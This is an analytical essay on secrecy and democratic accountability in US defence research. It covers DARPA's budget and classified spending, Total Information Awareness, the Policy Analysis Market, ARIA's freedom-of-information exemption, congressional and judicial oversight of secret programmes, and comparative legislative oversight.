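In August, the Department of War ordered 30 universities to review their foreign partnerships within two weeks or risk losing funding, as Hollingsworth reported in *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (2026). The universities had to assess whether their partnerships exposed sensitive or export-controlled research, end the problematic ones, and report to the department by 31 August. An anonymous official said that Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins were among the 30. In July, the department had updated a list of 130 foreign institutions, mostly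 Chinese, that it accused of activities that make the theft of American research more likely.

Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. She told Hollingsworth that her council had helped draw up the first version of the list, and that most of its members had since moved away from research partnerships with the institutions on it. She feared that the department would blame universities for partnerships that began before the list existed.

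*Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reports that all 30 universities had complied by October, with more than 80 "termination-related actions" by the department's count. Some of the terminations were precautionary and involved institutions not on the list. The department praised seven universities for doing more than required, including the University of Southern California, where a co-author of the language-model paper works.

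None of these measures, as the department has described them, restricts publication. In the June call DARPA repeated its policy that publication of fundamental research should remain "unrestricted to the maximum extent possible", so the part of Young's 2008 memorandum about publishing still holds. The new rules weaken the part about foreign researchers. They are aimed at institutions and affiliations, not nationality, but they make some collaborations impossible and others risky enough for a cautious university to drop. When two laboratories stop working together, the papers they would have written together are lost, even though nobody has censored them.

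### What DARPA's budget reveals about secrecy

The budget might seem a more direct way to find out how open DARPA is. For fiscal year 2027 the agency requested $5,039.4 million, which the Department of War divides as follows:

| Category | Request ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 387.6 | 7.7% |
| Applied research | 2,098.8 | 41.6% |
| Advanced technology development | 2,439.5 | 48.4% |
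| Management support | 113.5 | 2.3% |

The request is about 5 per cent more than DARPA's total for 2026, if that total includes $467.0 million from a separate budget law. The request leaves out $174.3 million for DARPA's part in Golden Dome, the planned missile defence system, which has its own fund.

The categories measure how close a technology is to practical use, and do not by themselves determine whether DARPA's work is open or secret. The 2015 instruction treats basic and applied research, the first two categories, as fundamental and therefore open unless an exception applies. That exception can cover any applied project that would disclose military performance. The Army's applied research request for 2027 includes $32.9 million for classified programmes.

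DARPA describes some of its advanced development work in some detail. *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012), a DARPA budget document for a programme on connecting military forces, describes plans for a four-legged robot that would carry 400 pounds of equipment for 20 miles, and lists the cost for each year and the tests to come. The same programme had a separate project titled only "Classified". An unclassified project can still need DARPA's permission before anyone publishes the results, and no budget category identifies such projects.

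### The classified lines

DARPA labels some of its secret spending. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) lists $193.7 million for "Classified DARPA Programs" in fiscal year 2009 and a request for $167.0 million for 2011. The entry has the sentence "Details will be provided under separate cover" in place of the achievements and plans listed for other programmes. DARPA includes these classified programmes in the annual report to Congress on special access programmes.

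DARPA requested $974.0 million for DAT-06, its main classified project in the 2026 budget, according to Forecast International's *DARPA's Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization*, which takes the figure from DARPA's budget justification book. That is five times the 2009 figure, but it does not show that secret work at DARPA grew fivefold, because the line for "Classified DARPA Programs" never covered all of the agency's classified spending.

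A programme for command, control and communications had a classified project of its own. According to *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2005), it received $49.9 million in 2004, and DARPA then expected it to cost $68.1 million in 2009 and $59.0 million in 2011. By 2011 the network warfare programme with the four-legged robot was also spending $115.5 million on its classified project. The published figures are patchy and of different kinds:

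| Classified line | Fiscal year | $ million | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command, control and communications | 2004 | 49.9 | Prior-year figure |
| | 2005 | 66.0 | Current-year figure |
| | 2009 | 68.1 | Forecast from 2005 |
| | 2011 | 59.0 | Forecast from 2005 |
| Classified DARPA Programs | 2009 | 193.7 | Actual |
| | 2010 | 177.6 | Estimate |
| | 2011 | 167.0 | Request |
| Network-centric warfare | 2011 | 115.5 | Prior-year figure |
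| | 2012 | 97.7 | Current-year figure |
| | 2013 | 114.0 | Request |
| DAT-06 | 2026 | 974.0 | Request |

The best year for comparison is 2011, for which there are figures for three classified lines. They total about $340 million, so DAT-06 in 2026 was nearly three times as large, before allowing for inflation. This comparison is rough because the 2011 total combines a request, a later report and an old forecast, and DARPA may have moved money between the lines in the meantime. Other programmes may also have included classified projects, which would make the growth smaller still.

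Academic computer scientists complained that under Tony Tether, who directed DARPA from 2001 to 2009, the agency was moving money away from open university research towards classified and short-term work. The classified command and control project did grow by about a third between 2004 and 2005. But DARPA expected it to shrink the next year, and to make up roughly a quarter of its parent programme in 2009, about the same share as in 2004.

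The $193.7 million in 2009 is consistent with a larger shift, but confirming one would require a figure for 2001. If there was a shift, it did not end when Tether left. In February 2010 DARPA was planning to spend $314.7 million on the same budget line in 2012, nearly twice its request for 2011. Growth continued after that in at least one area, command, control and communications. DARPA attributed part of an increase there to "classified program expansion" in its *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018), and gave the same reason in the 2019 exhibit.

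Forecast International identifies DAT-06, which began in 2026, as the successor to NET-06, the classified project in the network warfare programme. The command, control and communications programme also had a classified project, CCC-06. HigherGov's *Command, Control and Communications Systems* notes that this programme's work was due to move into new budget lines from 2026, and some of it may have gone into DAT-06. The two older programmes spent a total of $1,430.0 million on open and secret projects in 2025. DARPA's classified spending could therefore have risen, fallen or stayed level when DAT-06 began.

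The size of DAT-06 since then is also uncertain. DARPA requested $1,733.5 million for the parent programme for 2026, according to HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development*, and 56 per cent of that was for DAT-06. Congress then provided $1,528.1 million for the programme in the regular budget and another $90.0 million through the separate law, but the summary tables do not break the money down by project. For 2027, DARPA has requested $1,568.1 million for the parent programme, so DAT-06 can account for at most 31 per cent of the agency's total request. Classified projects elsewhere in DARPA could make the secret share higher.

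## Whether open publication makes DARPA accountable

DARPA publishes much of the research it pays for and keeps the rest secret, which may seem to reconcile secrecy with democracy. One defence of this arrangement is that information flows only one way. This can mean that open results flow into classified work and little comes back, which lets a government keep secrets while science carries on as normal. It can also mean that DARPA tells the public about its work but the public has no say in return. The second meaning matters more for accountability, because it raises the question of whether people can do anything with what DARPA tells them.

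### How open research feeds secret work

Stealth aircraft are a clear case of open research flowing into secret military work, and here the research came from the Soviet Union. In *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* (1962), the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev calculated how the edges of an object scatter radar waves and compared his results with experiments. He wrote for physicists, radio engineers and advanced students. The US Air Force produced an English translation in 1971.

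When a radar wave hits metal, it creates electric currents in the surface that send out their own waves, some back towards the radar. An older method called physical optics treated the currents as uniform, which is a poor approximation near an edge. Ufimtsev added a correction for the extra "fringe" currents there, as the IEEE's *Physical theory of diffraction* explains. Engineers could then calculate how an aircraft's edges would scatter radar waves, and shape the aircraft to direct them away from the radar.

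The Northrop work that the government made secret in 1977 was based on Ufimtsev's theory. Ufimtsev and his institute also tried applying the theory to aeroplanes, but according to Collier the Soviet military showed no interest.

Someone who read all the open literature in 1978 could have known that the theory existed and that the US Air Force had thought it worth translating. A good engineer might have concluded that an aircraft could be made much harder to detect. But she could not have learned from the literature that the United States was building one, how well it worked or what it cost. She also could not have guessed the bomber's outline, which officials kept secret because it gave clues to how detectable the bomber was. If American papers on the subject had become scarce, she could not have told whether the work had succeeded or been abandoned.

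Open publication lets readers judge the science but not what the government does with it. For example, readers of the language-model paper that DARPA helped to fund cannot tell whether any secret programme is using the research.

### Total Information Awareness

Total Information Awareness (TIA) is a better test of the outward flow, because DARPA described the programme publicly from early on. In January 2002, after the September 11 attacks, DARPA set up an Information Awareness Office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral. The office planned a prototype system that would search huge collections of records for patterns suggesting that someone was preparing an attack. Poindexter was a poor choice for winning the public's trust, because as President Reagan's national security adviser he had played a central part in the Iran-Contra scandal, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and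 used the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua.

DARPA's budget papers revealed enough for the Congressional Research Service to list the office's 16 research efforts, and the cost of most of them, in *Total Information Awareness Programs*. One effort would identify people at a distance by their faces or the way they walked. Another, Genisys, would combine databases into an "ultra-large all-source information repository".

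The papers also let outsiders check officials' claims. Edward Aldridge, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, put TIA's funding for 2003 at $10 million. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, calculated $112 million. The congressional analysts found that $10 million was the cost of joining the pieces, while the office as a whole was to get $137.5 million. Aldridge's figure was accurate but very misleading about the size of the effort.

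The analysts also questioned whether the system could work. They imagined a database of a million records that included 5,000 terrorists, and a system that flagged 30 per cent of the terrorists and, by mistake, 30 per cent of everyone else:

- terrorists flagged: 0.30 × 5,000 = 1,500
- others flagged: 0.30 × 995,000 = 298,500

Investigators would have to check 300,000 cases, or 200 for every terrorist they found. The percentages were only illustrative, and DARPA replied that it would tag suspects only after several kinds of check. The objection was still serious, and people outside the agency could raise it because DARPA had explained roughly what it planned to do.

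The public objected mostly on privacy grounds, and Congress responded quickly. In November 2002 Senator Charles Grassley asked the Defense Department's inspector general for an audit. In February 2003 Congress adopted an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden that would cut off funding for Total Information Awareness (TIA) unless the administration sent a detailed report within 90 days, or the president certified that sending one was impracticable and that stopping the research would endanger national security. The report had to cover the programme's costs, its likely effectiveness and its effect on civil liberties. The amendment also barred the department from deploying any part of TIA or transferring it to another agency without specific approval from Congress, except for military operations abroad and foreign intelligence about non-Americans.

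The administration met the deadline with the Department of Defense's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003). Officials said they had changed "Total" to "Terrorism" because the old name made some people think the system would compile dossiers on Americans. They also said DARPA was testing the system only on artificial data and on intelligence the government had obtained legally.

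By then, DARPA had published its plans, and citizens and legislators had objected. Officials had to answer in writing before anyone could use the system on the public.

### The Policy Analysis Market

Poindexter's office also paid for research on prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if a given event happens, so that the price serves as a forecast. In one project, the Policy Analysis Market, members of the public were to forecast events in the Middle East. The economist Robin Hanson, who helped design it, recalls in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* that traders would have predicted military activity, political instability and economic growth in eight countries. They could also have bet on combinations, such as how moving American troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there. The organisers limited each bet to a few tens of dollars.

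The project had a public website. Its designer had included colourful examples of possible bets in the faint background of a sample screen, including the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. On 28 July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan held a press conference to denounce the project. Dorgan told the Senate that the idea was "unbelievably stupid" and urged people to look at the website for themselves (Congressional Record, *DARPA and the Futures Market*, 2003). The Pentagon cancelled the project the next day. A press release from Wyden's office, *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003), credited him with having "exposed" it.

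Hanson thinks the project was treated unfairly. He denies that the team planned to let people bet on individual terrorist attacks, and says nobody from Congress asked the researchers whether the charge was true. There was certainly some confusion about the plans, since Dorgan expected trading to start on 1 October and eventually involve 10,000 people, whereas Hanson says the team planned to begin with 100 testers and open to the public in January.

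DARPA's *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003) described the purpose of the research as predicting terrorist attacks in order to prevent them, so the senators had not invented their examples. The director now doubted, among other things, whether the market could withstand manipulation by adversaries. Hanson's team had been running experiments on manipulation from the start, so the concern was not new.

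The market shows that openness can lead to a hasty decision. Within a day, legislators used their power to stop the project. DARPA gave in without publicly defending the research, and the senators did not wait to hear from the people doing it. Accountability requires an explanation as well as a sanction, and the public got a quick sanction with little explanation.

### What continued in secret

In September 2003 negotiators from the House and Senate agreed to end TIA's funding and close Poindexter's office. They let DARPA keep a few of the office's projects, mainly on translation, war games and early warning of biological attack. Wyden said "the lights are out", according to Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003).

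Some of the work continued elsewhere. The law, as printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), exempted certain "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for counterterrorism. The exempted work came under the foreign intelligence budget, and Congress described it only in a classified annex. The agencies could use the tools only in lawful military operations abroad, or for foreign intelligence work either wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens.

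In *TIA Lives On* (National Journal, 2006), the journalist Shane Harris reported where some of the research had gone. The core prototype had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity, a research group at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and had become "Basketball". Genoa II, a project to help analysts anticipate attacks, became "Topsail". The contractor on the prototype told its staff to refer to TIA as terminated. Harris also reported that the privacy-protection technology might have been dropped or cut back after the move.

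Harris relied on anonymous sources and documents, some of them public. One document described Basketball in exactly the words that contract papers had used for the TIA prototype in 2002. He could match the two only because DARPA's programme had left an open record before the work became secret. The documents did not show that the NSA was using these tools to eavesdrop on Americans, and the agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had the projects.

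At a Senate hearing that month, Wyden asked whether Poindexter's programmes were "going on somewhere else". The directors of national intelligence and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) said they did not know. General Michael Hayden, who had recently run the NSA, asked to answer in closed session. Wyden may have known more than he could say in public, but even a voter who had followed the affair would have learned nothing from the reply.

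Some observers expected this. David Sobel of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* that closing the office did not end the government's data-mining efforts but "drives them underground". Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, But NIMD Lives On* (2003) noted in the same week that a related intelligence programme had survived. An official could reasonably conclude that TIA's mistake was to describe its work publicly.

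That danger is real, but the episode is weak evidence that DARPA itself learned to hide its work. Congress wrote the classified exception and attached a limit that addressed the main public complaint, spying on Americans. Openness worked for DARPA's own programme, in the sense that people who objected to it found out in time and their representatives stopped it by cutting its funding. The failure came later, when the work passed to other agencies and the public could not check whether they complied with the limit. If legislators examine open programmes more severely than secret ones, they reward secrecy, even if they don't intend to.

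### The right to ask

Another weakness of publication is that the agency decides what to publish. Freedom-of-information laws partly correct this by letting anyone request records, though some, such as classified ones, are exempt. IEEE Spectrum reported that advocacy groups used the American law to obtain documents showing that TIA had agreed to fund 26 research projects.

DARPA is subject to that law, and the records released so far include lists of its funding for many of the years since 1996, according to an index kept by Washington Headquarters Services, a Pentagon support agency. But people who filed requests through the website MuckRock waited 307 days on average, against a legal limit of 20, and about 12 per cent of their requests succeeded, according to the site's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*. MuckRock's users may ask for unusually sensitive records, so the success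 rate for all requests could be higher.

The British Parliament created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in 2022 to fund ambitious research, partly on DARPA's model but without a defence mission. Ministers exempted it from the UK's Freedom of Information Act, which also does not cover the royal family or the intelligence services.

The House of Lords debated ARIA's exemption from freedom of information requests in November 2021 (Hansard, *Grand Committee*, 2021). Lord Callanan, the minister, argued that ARIA would have only tens of staff and that, as a new and exciting agency, it would attract far more requests than they could handle. Baroness Noakes feared that disclosure would make staff cautious when the agency was meant to take risks. Lord Broers, an engineer, worried that companies would not share trade secrets with an agency that might have to release them.

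Opponents had good replies to much of this. Lord Clement-Jones pointed out that the Act already protected trade secrets and research interests, though Callanan answered that staff would still have to process every request. Lord Fox objected that under the government's plan ARIA would be "holding the brush" that painted the picture of its own work. Baroness Chapman, for the Labour opposition, saw the issue as the balance of power between governments and citizens.

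Lord Browne cited figures from the Campaign for Freedom of Information. Between 2009 and 2019, the US Department of Defense received an average of 47 freedom of information requests a year that referred to DARPA. Six British research councils received an average of 48 each in 2017–18, while the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice each received nearly 5,000 in 2019. Browne concluded that ARIA would probably receive a manageable number and that requests had not stopped DARPA from succeeding.

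Callanan rejected the comparison, saying that DARPA charged a standard fee, which would put people off. MuckRock's figures cast doubt on this, since DARPA required a fee for only about 1 per cent of the requests filed through the site. A better objection is that DARPA does not handle requests alone. DARPA's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* directs them to an office serving the secretary of defense. But this also suggests a remedy, since ARIA's parent department could handle ARIA's requests.

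Callanan still meant ARIA to be accountable. It must publish an annual report and accounts, and the National Audit Office audits it every year. Its chief executive answers to the Public Accounts Committee, and Hansard's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill* (2021) records Callanan reminding peers that select committees can send for "persons, papers and records". These powers are stronger than any citizen's. But members of Parliament have little time, and a committee can miss a problem that someone with a particular interest would think to ask about.

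In July 2025 Labour's science minister, Lord Vallance, refused to end the exemption that his party had voted against in opposition, according to Hansard (2025). He argued that ARIA already published an exceptional amount and that DARPA was much larger. ARIA had spent 300 hours in recent months on requests under the Environmental Information Regulations, a separate law that still applies to it. That is about eight weeks' work for one person, a noticeable but not crippling burden for a small agency.

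The environmental requests show that a right to ask can bring out information an agency has not published. In August 2024 two journalists asked ARIA about its "Scoping Our Planet" project, which funds ways of measuring the climate. ARIA replied that this was not environmental information, and repeated the claim after an internal review. Prospect's *Uncovering the secrets of ARIA* (2025) reports that ARIA disclosed the details in February 2025, after the Information Commissioner sided with the journalists. ARIA could evidently have released them when it was first asked.

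A request can be useful even when it uncovers nothing hidden. Another person asked about ARIA's research on cooling the climate and received the project proposals, but suspected that there was more. In ICO's *Advanced Research & Invention Agency* (2026), the Commissioner found that ARIA probably held nothing further. The public did not have to take ARIA's answer on trust, because an independent official had checked it.

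Citizens have a legal right to request information from DARPA, which has secrets to protect, but not from ARIA, a civilian agency modelled on it. Supporters of ARIA's exemption argue that it saves time and encourages boldness, but Browne's figures considerably weaken both arguments.

### DARPA's ethics advisers

DARPA also seeks advice on the ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI) of its research. DARPA says that a visiting scholar helps its staff with this, and that programme managers and researchers talk to likely users and the public while developing a programme.

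The scholar's advice comes while it can still change a programme, so this arrangement does well on timing, one of the five parts of accountability. It also covers the right subjects, including whether a technology is ethical, which a budget line cannot show. Each programme has a manager who could answer for it. But DARPA's description gives the scholar a supporting role inside the agency, so it is unclear whether the manager has to answer to anyone independent. The description mentions no power to delay or stop a programme and no duty to publish the advice. An outsider cannot tell whether DARPA followed the scholar's advice, ignored it or never asked for it.

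The Pentagon set up more formal oversight for TIA in February 2003. It created a board of senior officials to make rules for using the tools, and a separate committee of outside experts to advise the secretary of defense. The committee was more independent than the board, whose members were overseeing their own department, but only the board had power. Wyden and a spokesman for the American Civil Liberties Union each said that Congress still needed to oversee the programme, according to the Congressional Research Service.

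After Congress had cut funding for Total Information Awareness (TIA), the DoD Inspector General concluded that DARPA could have done more to guard against government abuse of the technology. The auditors did not find that TIA had violated anyone's privacy, but they recommended a privacy assessment before any similar research went ahead. DARPA's director objected that no rule had required one. Advisers may well have seen the need for an assessment, but the agency could decline because no rule or body could compel it to do one.

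### Results and plans

The publication of its plans brought TIA down. The programme had hardly begun to produce results when Congress intervened, and critics worked from budget papers, project descriptions and a website. If DARPA had published only scientific papers, the critics might have learned a few years later that its face-recognition methods had improved, with little idea of what the methods were for.

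Publishing results helps scientists and leaves a record that a journalist can later compare with a secret programme. But results are usually published after the decision to fund the research, and they rarely explain what the government wants the research for. To hold DARPA to account, people outside it need to know its purposes and costs while they can still object, and someone who hears the objection must be able to stop the work. Congress had that power over TIA and would have had it even if DARPA had published nothing, though far fewer people would have known to ask Congress to use it.

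## How legislatures and courts oversee programmes the public cannot see

When the public cannot see a programme, many democracies rely on delegated oversight by a small group of cleared legislators. For a secret American aircraft it works roughly like this:

1. Congress assigns some of its members to committees that supervise the Department of Defense.
2. The department tells those committees about the aircraft and what it will cost.
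3. Members question officials behind closed doors, with help from any staff who have the right clearance.
4. The committees recommend paying for the aircraft, cutting its funds or attaching conditions, and put the details in a classified annex to the spending bill.
5. The whole House and Senate vote on the bill, and most members rely on the committees' judgement.
6. Voters decide whether to re-elect these people, having seen almost none of this work.

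Oversight fails if the department tells the committees too little or too late, or if the members who hear about the aircraft lack the time or the will to challenge it. The B-2 stealth bomber programme tested nearly every stage of this oversight.

### The stealth bomber

The eight members of Congress who knew about the stealth programmes in the early 1980s came from the armed services and defence appropriations committees. They could question Weinberger in private, but they could not share the bomber's secret costs with their colleagues. Collier compares them to the "gang of eight", the congressional leaders who hear about the most sensitive intelligence operations.

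Withholding the bomber's costs began to hurt it politically. Senator John Glenn of Ohio complained to an aide about the money going into "black" programmes, the Pentagon's term for highly secret ones. He warned Weinberger that withholding the costs was "eroding congressional support for the program". Glenn was a former military pilot and astronaut, and was not hostile to advanced aircraft. Reporters were also investigating, and one of them, Tim Weiner, won a Pulitzer Prize in 1988 for his work on the secret research budget. Collier considers the press an important reason why oversight expanded.

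Les Aspin, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, and Bill Dickinson, its senior Republican, wrote the 1986 letter to Weinberger. They accepted that some programmes had to be secret, but wanted as much of the defence effort as possible to be open. They asked for "the most basic numbers" on the bomber and on a new cruise missile. Weinberger released only some of what they wanted, and did so partly because he expected to have to disclose it eventually.

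Congress then wrote the request into the defence authorisation act for fiscal years 1988 and 1989. The act required certain features of the bomber to stay classified, but it also required the secretary to disclose other information that would not endanger national security. Disclosure was still partial, but Congress now had a say in it instead of leaving the choice to the official responsible for the programme.

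By 1989 Aspin estimated that each aircraft would cost more than a billion dollars. The government eventually cut the order to 20, at a total cost of $44.7 billion, or more than $2 billion each. The ending of the Cold War also weakened the case for a bomber designed to get past Soviet radar, so the cut does not prove that earlier disclosure would have saved money. But by the time most members of Congress could judge the price, Northrop had designed the aircraft and turned an old car factory into a plant to build it.

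Collier's view that secrecy and oversight can coexist fits the rules Congress wrote afterwards much better than the arrangement those rules replaced. The eight members may have asked hard questions in private, but the public got its figures only after legislators had complained in writing and reporters had started investigating.

### The law on special access programmes

The main rules are in section 119 of Title 10, the part of the US Code on the armed forces. According to the notes in the official text, govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the section comes from the same 1987 statute that forced disclosures about the bomber.

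Section 119 requires the secretary of defense's annual report on special access programmes to give the committees a brief description of each programme, its main milestones, its cost in every past year, and estimates for the current year, the budget year and the four years after that. A separate report on new programmes must justify the special secrecy and identify any similar existing programme or technology. A member who reads these reports carefully could notice that a project was over budget or duplicated another one. The reports are much less useful for deciding whether a weapon is wise or lawful, because the section does not require test results or a legal review.

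It is also uncertain whether the secretary still has to send the annual reports. A note in the official text lists them among requirements that ended on 31 December 2021 under a 2016 law, although the wording of section 119, including the 1 March deadline, has not changed. The committees may now have to ask for information that used to arrive automatically, but the department has a reason to provide it because it needs their support to get its money.

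Under section 119, the department may not begin a special access programme until it has notified the defence committees and 30 days have passed. Congress added this rule in 1990. It also changed when the secretary must report changes to existing programmes. The secretary had been allowed to report a change in a programme's status up to 30 days afterwards, but must now normally report a planned change in classification at least 14 days beforehand. Both amendments gave the committees a chance to object before the department acted. However, 30 days is a short time to assess an aircraft that may take a decade to build, and the committees have no veto under section 119.

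The secretary can also waive part of the reporting, deciding case by case to leave out information whose inclusion would harm national security. The omitted information, and the reason for omitting it, then go only to the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee. The law counts six committees and subcommittees for this purpose, so at most 12 people receive it, not many more than the eight who knew about the stealth bomber. The number is smaller if someone leads two of them.

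The waiver covers the reports but not the 30-day notice. All members of the defence committees should therefore be able to learn that a new programme exists, even if only their leaders learn the details. But the law does not specify what the notice must contain, so a code name and a single sentence might be enough.

The department can also restrict access to a classified project without making it a special access programme, through what it calls "alternative compensatory control measures". That might have been an easy way around section 119, so Congress wrote a parallel section, 119a, which requires similar reports on these projects. The official text on govinfo contains the same kind of waiver and a similar rule about notice before a project starts, though with an exception. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119a*, an unofficial summary, the section also bars the secretary of defense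 and the director of national intelligence from denying the defence committees access to classified programmes that the committees could see when the 2022 defence act became law.

### What informed members can do

Committee members who dislike a secret programme have power over it. They can recommend less money, write a ban on a particular use into the classified annex, or call the programme's managers to a closed hearing. They can also delay other things the department wants. Officials who expect to need the committee's help next year have good reason to take a private complaint seriously.

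Members can do much less outside the committee room. The Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in debate, but their own chamber can punish them for revealing a secret. They therefore have trouble winning over colleagues who do not know what the argument is about.

In December 2004 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told the Senate that a major secret programme was unjustified and wasteful. His committee had voted two years running to end it, but other legislators had kept it going. Rockefeller could not tell the Senate what the programme was, although newspapers soon reported that it was a stealthy spy satellite. The committee had examined an expensive technology and rejected it, as delegated oversight is meant to allow, but voters could not judge whether the committee or its opponents were right.

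### How much there is to oversee

The Department of War budget gives some idea of the committees' workload, although the secret share depends heavily on which total one uses:

| Fiscal year | Classified programmes ($ billion) | RDT&E ($ billion) | Classified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual | 35.3 | 143.3 | 24.6% |
| 2026, annual budget only | 31.6 | 144.9 | 21.8% |
| 2026, including a separate law | 37.2 | 210.4 | 17.7% |
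| 2027, discretionary request | 58.7 | 218.8 | 26.8% |
| 2027, total request | 58.7 | 343.7 | 17.1% |

The discretionary request goes through the annual spending bills. For 2027 the department also wants $124.9 billion of "mandatory" research money outside those bills, but none of the classified line is in that part, so the discretionary figures make the fairer comparison with 2025. The secret share of the discretionary research budget rose only slightly, from 24.6 to 26.8 per cent, but the amount rose by two-thirds because the total also grew very quickly. The committees would have $23 billion more secret research to examine than two years earlier.

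A secret share of about a quarter of defence research and development is high but not new. *Classified Funding in the FY 2010 Defense Budget Request* (Harrison 2009) estimated that the share was 23 per cent in 1987, 13 per cent in 1995 and 25 per cent in 2001. Harrison included programmes with code names or uninformative titles, which the official budget line leaves out, so his figures are not strictly comparable with those for 2027. One of his examples, the Navy's LINK PLUMERIA, has now been in the budget under that name for at least 17 years.

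The classified line probably pays for much besides weapons. Harrison reported that the Air Force's budget was believed to help fund the CIA, the NSA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites. Air & Space Forces Magazine dates this practice back more than six decades. In 2027, $52.3 billion would pass through the Air Force department, equal to 13.4 per cent of its budget. In some past years the share exceeded 20 per cent.

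Attempts to end the practice, or at least to label the money more clearly, have failed. The Air & Space Forces Association, which publishes the magazine and supports the service, has its own reason to complain, because the extra billions make the Air Force look richer than it is. But the practice also makes oversight harder to follow. A line in the Air Force's research budget may pay for a satellite that another agency runs and that the intelligence committees know more about than the defence committees do.

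### Why courts seldom help

Citizens who distrust the committees might turn to the courts. William Richardson, a taxpayer from Pennsylvania, did so in the late 1960s after he asked for the CIA's accounts and could not get them. The Constitution requires the government to publish its accounts, but a 1949 statute lets the CIA keep its spending secret. Richardson argued that without the CIA's accounts he could not follow what Congress was doing or vote intelligently.

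In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Richardson lacked standing, the right to bring a case, because secrecy had harmed him no more than it harmed everyone else. It therefore did not decide whether the secret budget was constitutional. Chief Justice Warren Burger recognised that perhaps nobody could bring such a case, and took this as support for the view that the matter belonged to Congress and, ultimately, to the political process.

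This is somewhat circular, because Richardson went to court believing that secrecy had weakened the political process, and the Court told him to rely on that process. Justice Potter Stewart's dissent seems stronger. He reasoned that if the Constitution gives citizens a right to an account, officials injure a citizen by refusing to provide one, however many other people they refuse. Burger's view has the advantage of keeping judges out of disputes in which any taxpayer could challenge any policy.

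People who have suffered a personal injury have standing, but the government may invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The leading case arose from the 1948 crash in Georgia of an Air Force B-29 that was testing secret electronic equipment. Three civilian engineers were among the dead, and their widows sued and asked for the accident report.

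In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the Air Force's refusal to hand over its accident report on a B-29 crash. To invoke the state secrets privilege, the head of the department must claim it formally after personally considering the matter. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets. If that danger is clear enough from the circumstances, the judge should not insist on seeing the document, even in private.

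The widows settled for less than the trial court had awarded them. Half a century later, a daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report. It described failures in the aircraft's maintenance but gave no details of the secret equipment. The courts refused the families' request to reopen the case. A judge who had read the report in 1953 might still have accepted the Air Force's claim, but would have known what information the Air Force was protecting.

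The privilege can also stop a court from finding out why a secret programme failed. In 1991 the Navy cancelled the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft that was late and over budget, and demanded that the contractors return about $1.35 billion. They replied that the government had withheld knowledge of stealth that they needed to build the aircraft. Testing that defence in court would have exposed secrets, so in 2011 the Supreme Court left both sides where they had stood when the lawsuit began. The two sides settled in 2014 without a court deciding whether the government's secrecy was to blame, and the contractors gave the Navy aircraft and shipbuilding credits worth about $400 million in total.

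Judges have some good reasons to be cautious, since they know little about radar or aircraft design and a mistaken disclosure is irreversible. But their caution makes oversight by the legislature more important, because there is usually no other independent body with the power to investigate if a citizen suspects that a committee has missed something.

### Oversight in other democracies

Other democracies also rely on cleared legislators. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, compared oversight bodies in six countries. They asked whether each could lawfully receive a notice within 72 hours of its government authorising a cyber weapon that acts without human approval of each attack. Five of the six have some access to classified material, but nearly all of them face an obstacle when it comes to a particular operation:

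| Legislative body | Access to classified material | Obstacle to reviewing a particular operation |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | The prime minister must agree that the operation is not ongoing |
| United States: intelligence committees | Yes | None for covert action, but military cyber operations follow other rules |
| India: Standing Committee on Defence | No | No right to classified briefings |
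| Germany: Parliamentary Oversight Panel | Yes, but the government can refuse | The armed forces' cyber units are outside its remit |
| France: Parliamentary Delegation on Intelligence | Yes | The law excludes ongoing operations and the instructions for them |
| Australia: Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | Yes | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, present or proposed |

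Under existing law, at most one body, the American intelligence committees, could receive the notice. Malik and colleagues explain this as a bargain in which governments let legislators see secret files in return for a promise not to second-guess operations in progress. In Britain and Australia, the statutes that grant access also contain the restrictions.

The six sets of laws are complicated, and Malik and colleagues classified them without help from outside lawyers. They then had a language model classify the same laws three times without seeing their answers. Its answers exactly matched theirs on only 53 per cent of the entries, but all three runs produced the same overall finding, that only one body could receive the notice. That finding is therefore more reliable than some of the individual entries.

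The findings apply only partly to secret research. A laboratory's work on a new missile is not an operation, so a ban on examining operations need not stop a committee from asking about it. The greater difficulty may be that most of these bodies oversee intelligence agencies, while defence ministries do much of the weapons research. India's committee oversees the defence ministry, but it is the only one without a right to classified briefings.

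American law is also uneven. The secretary of defense must notify the defence committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation, such as a raid to kill or capture a particular person. For offensive cyber operations, the law requires only a quarterly briefing. A committee that hears about three months of operations at once will struggle to question any single decision.

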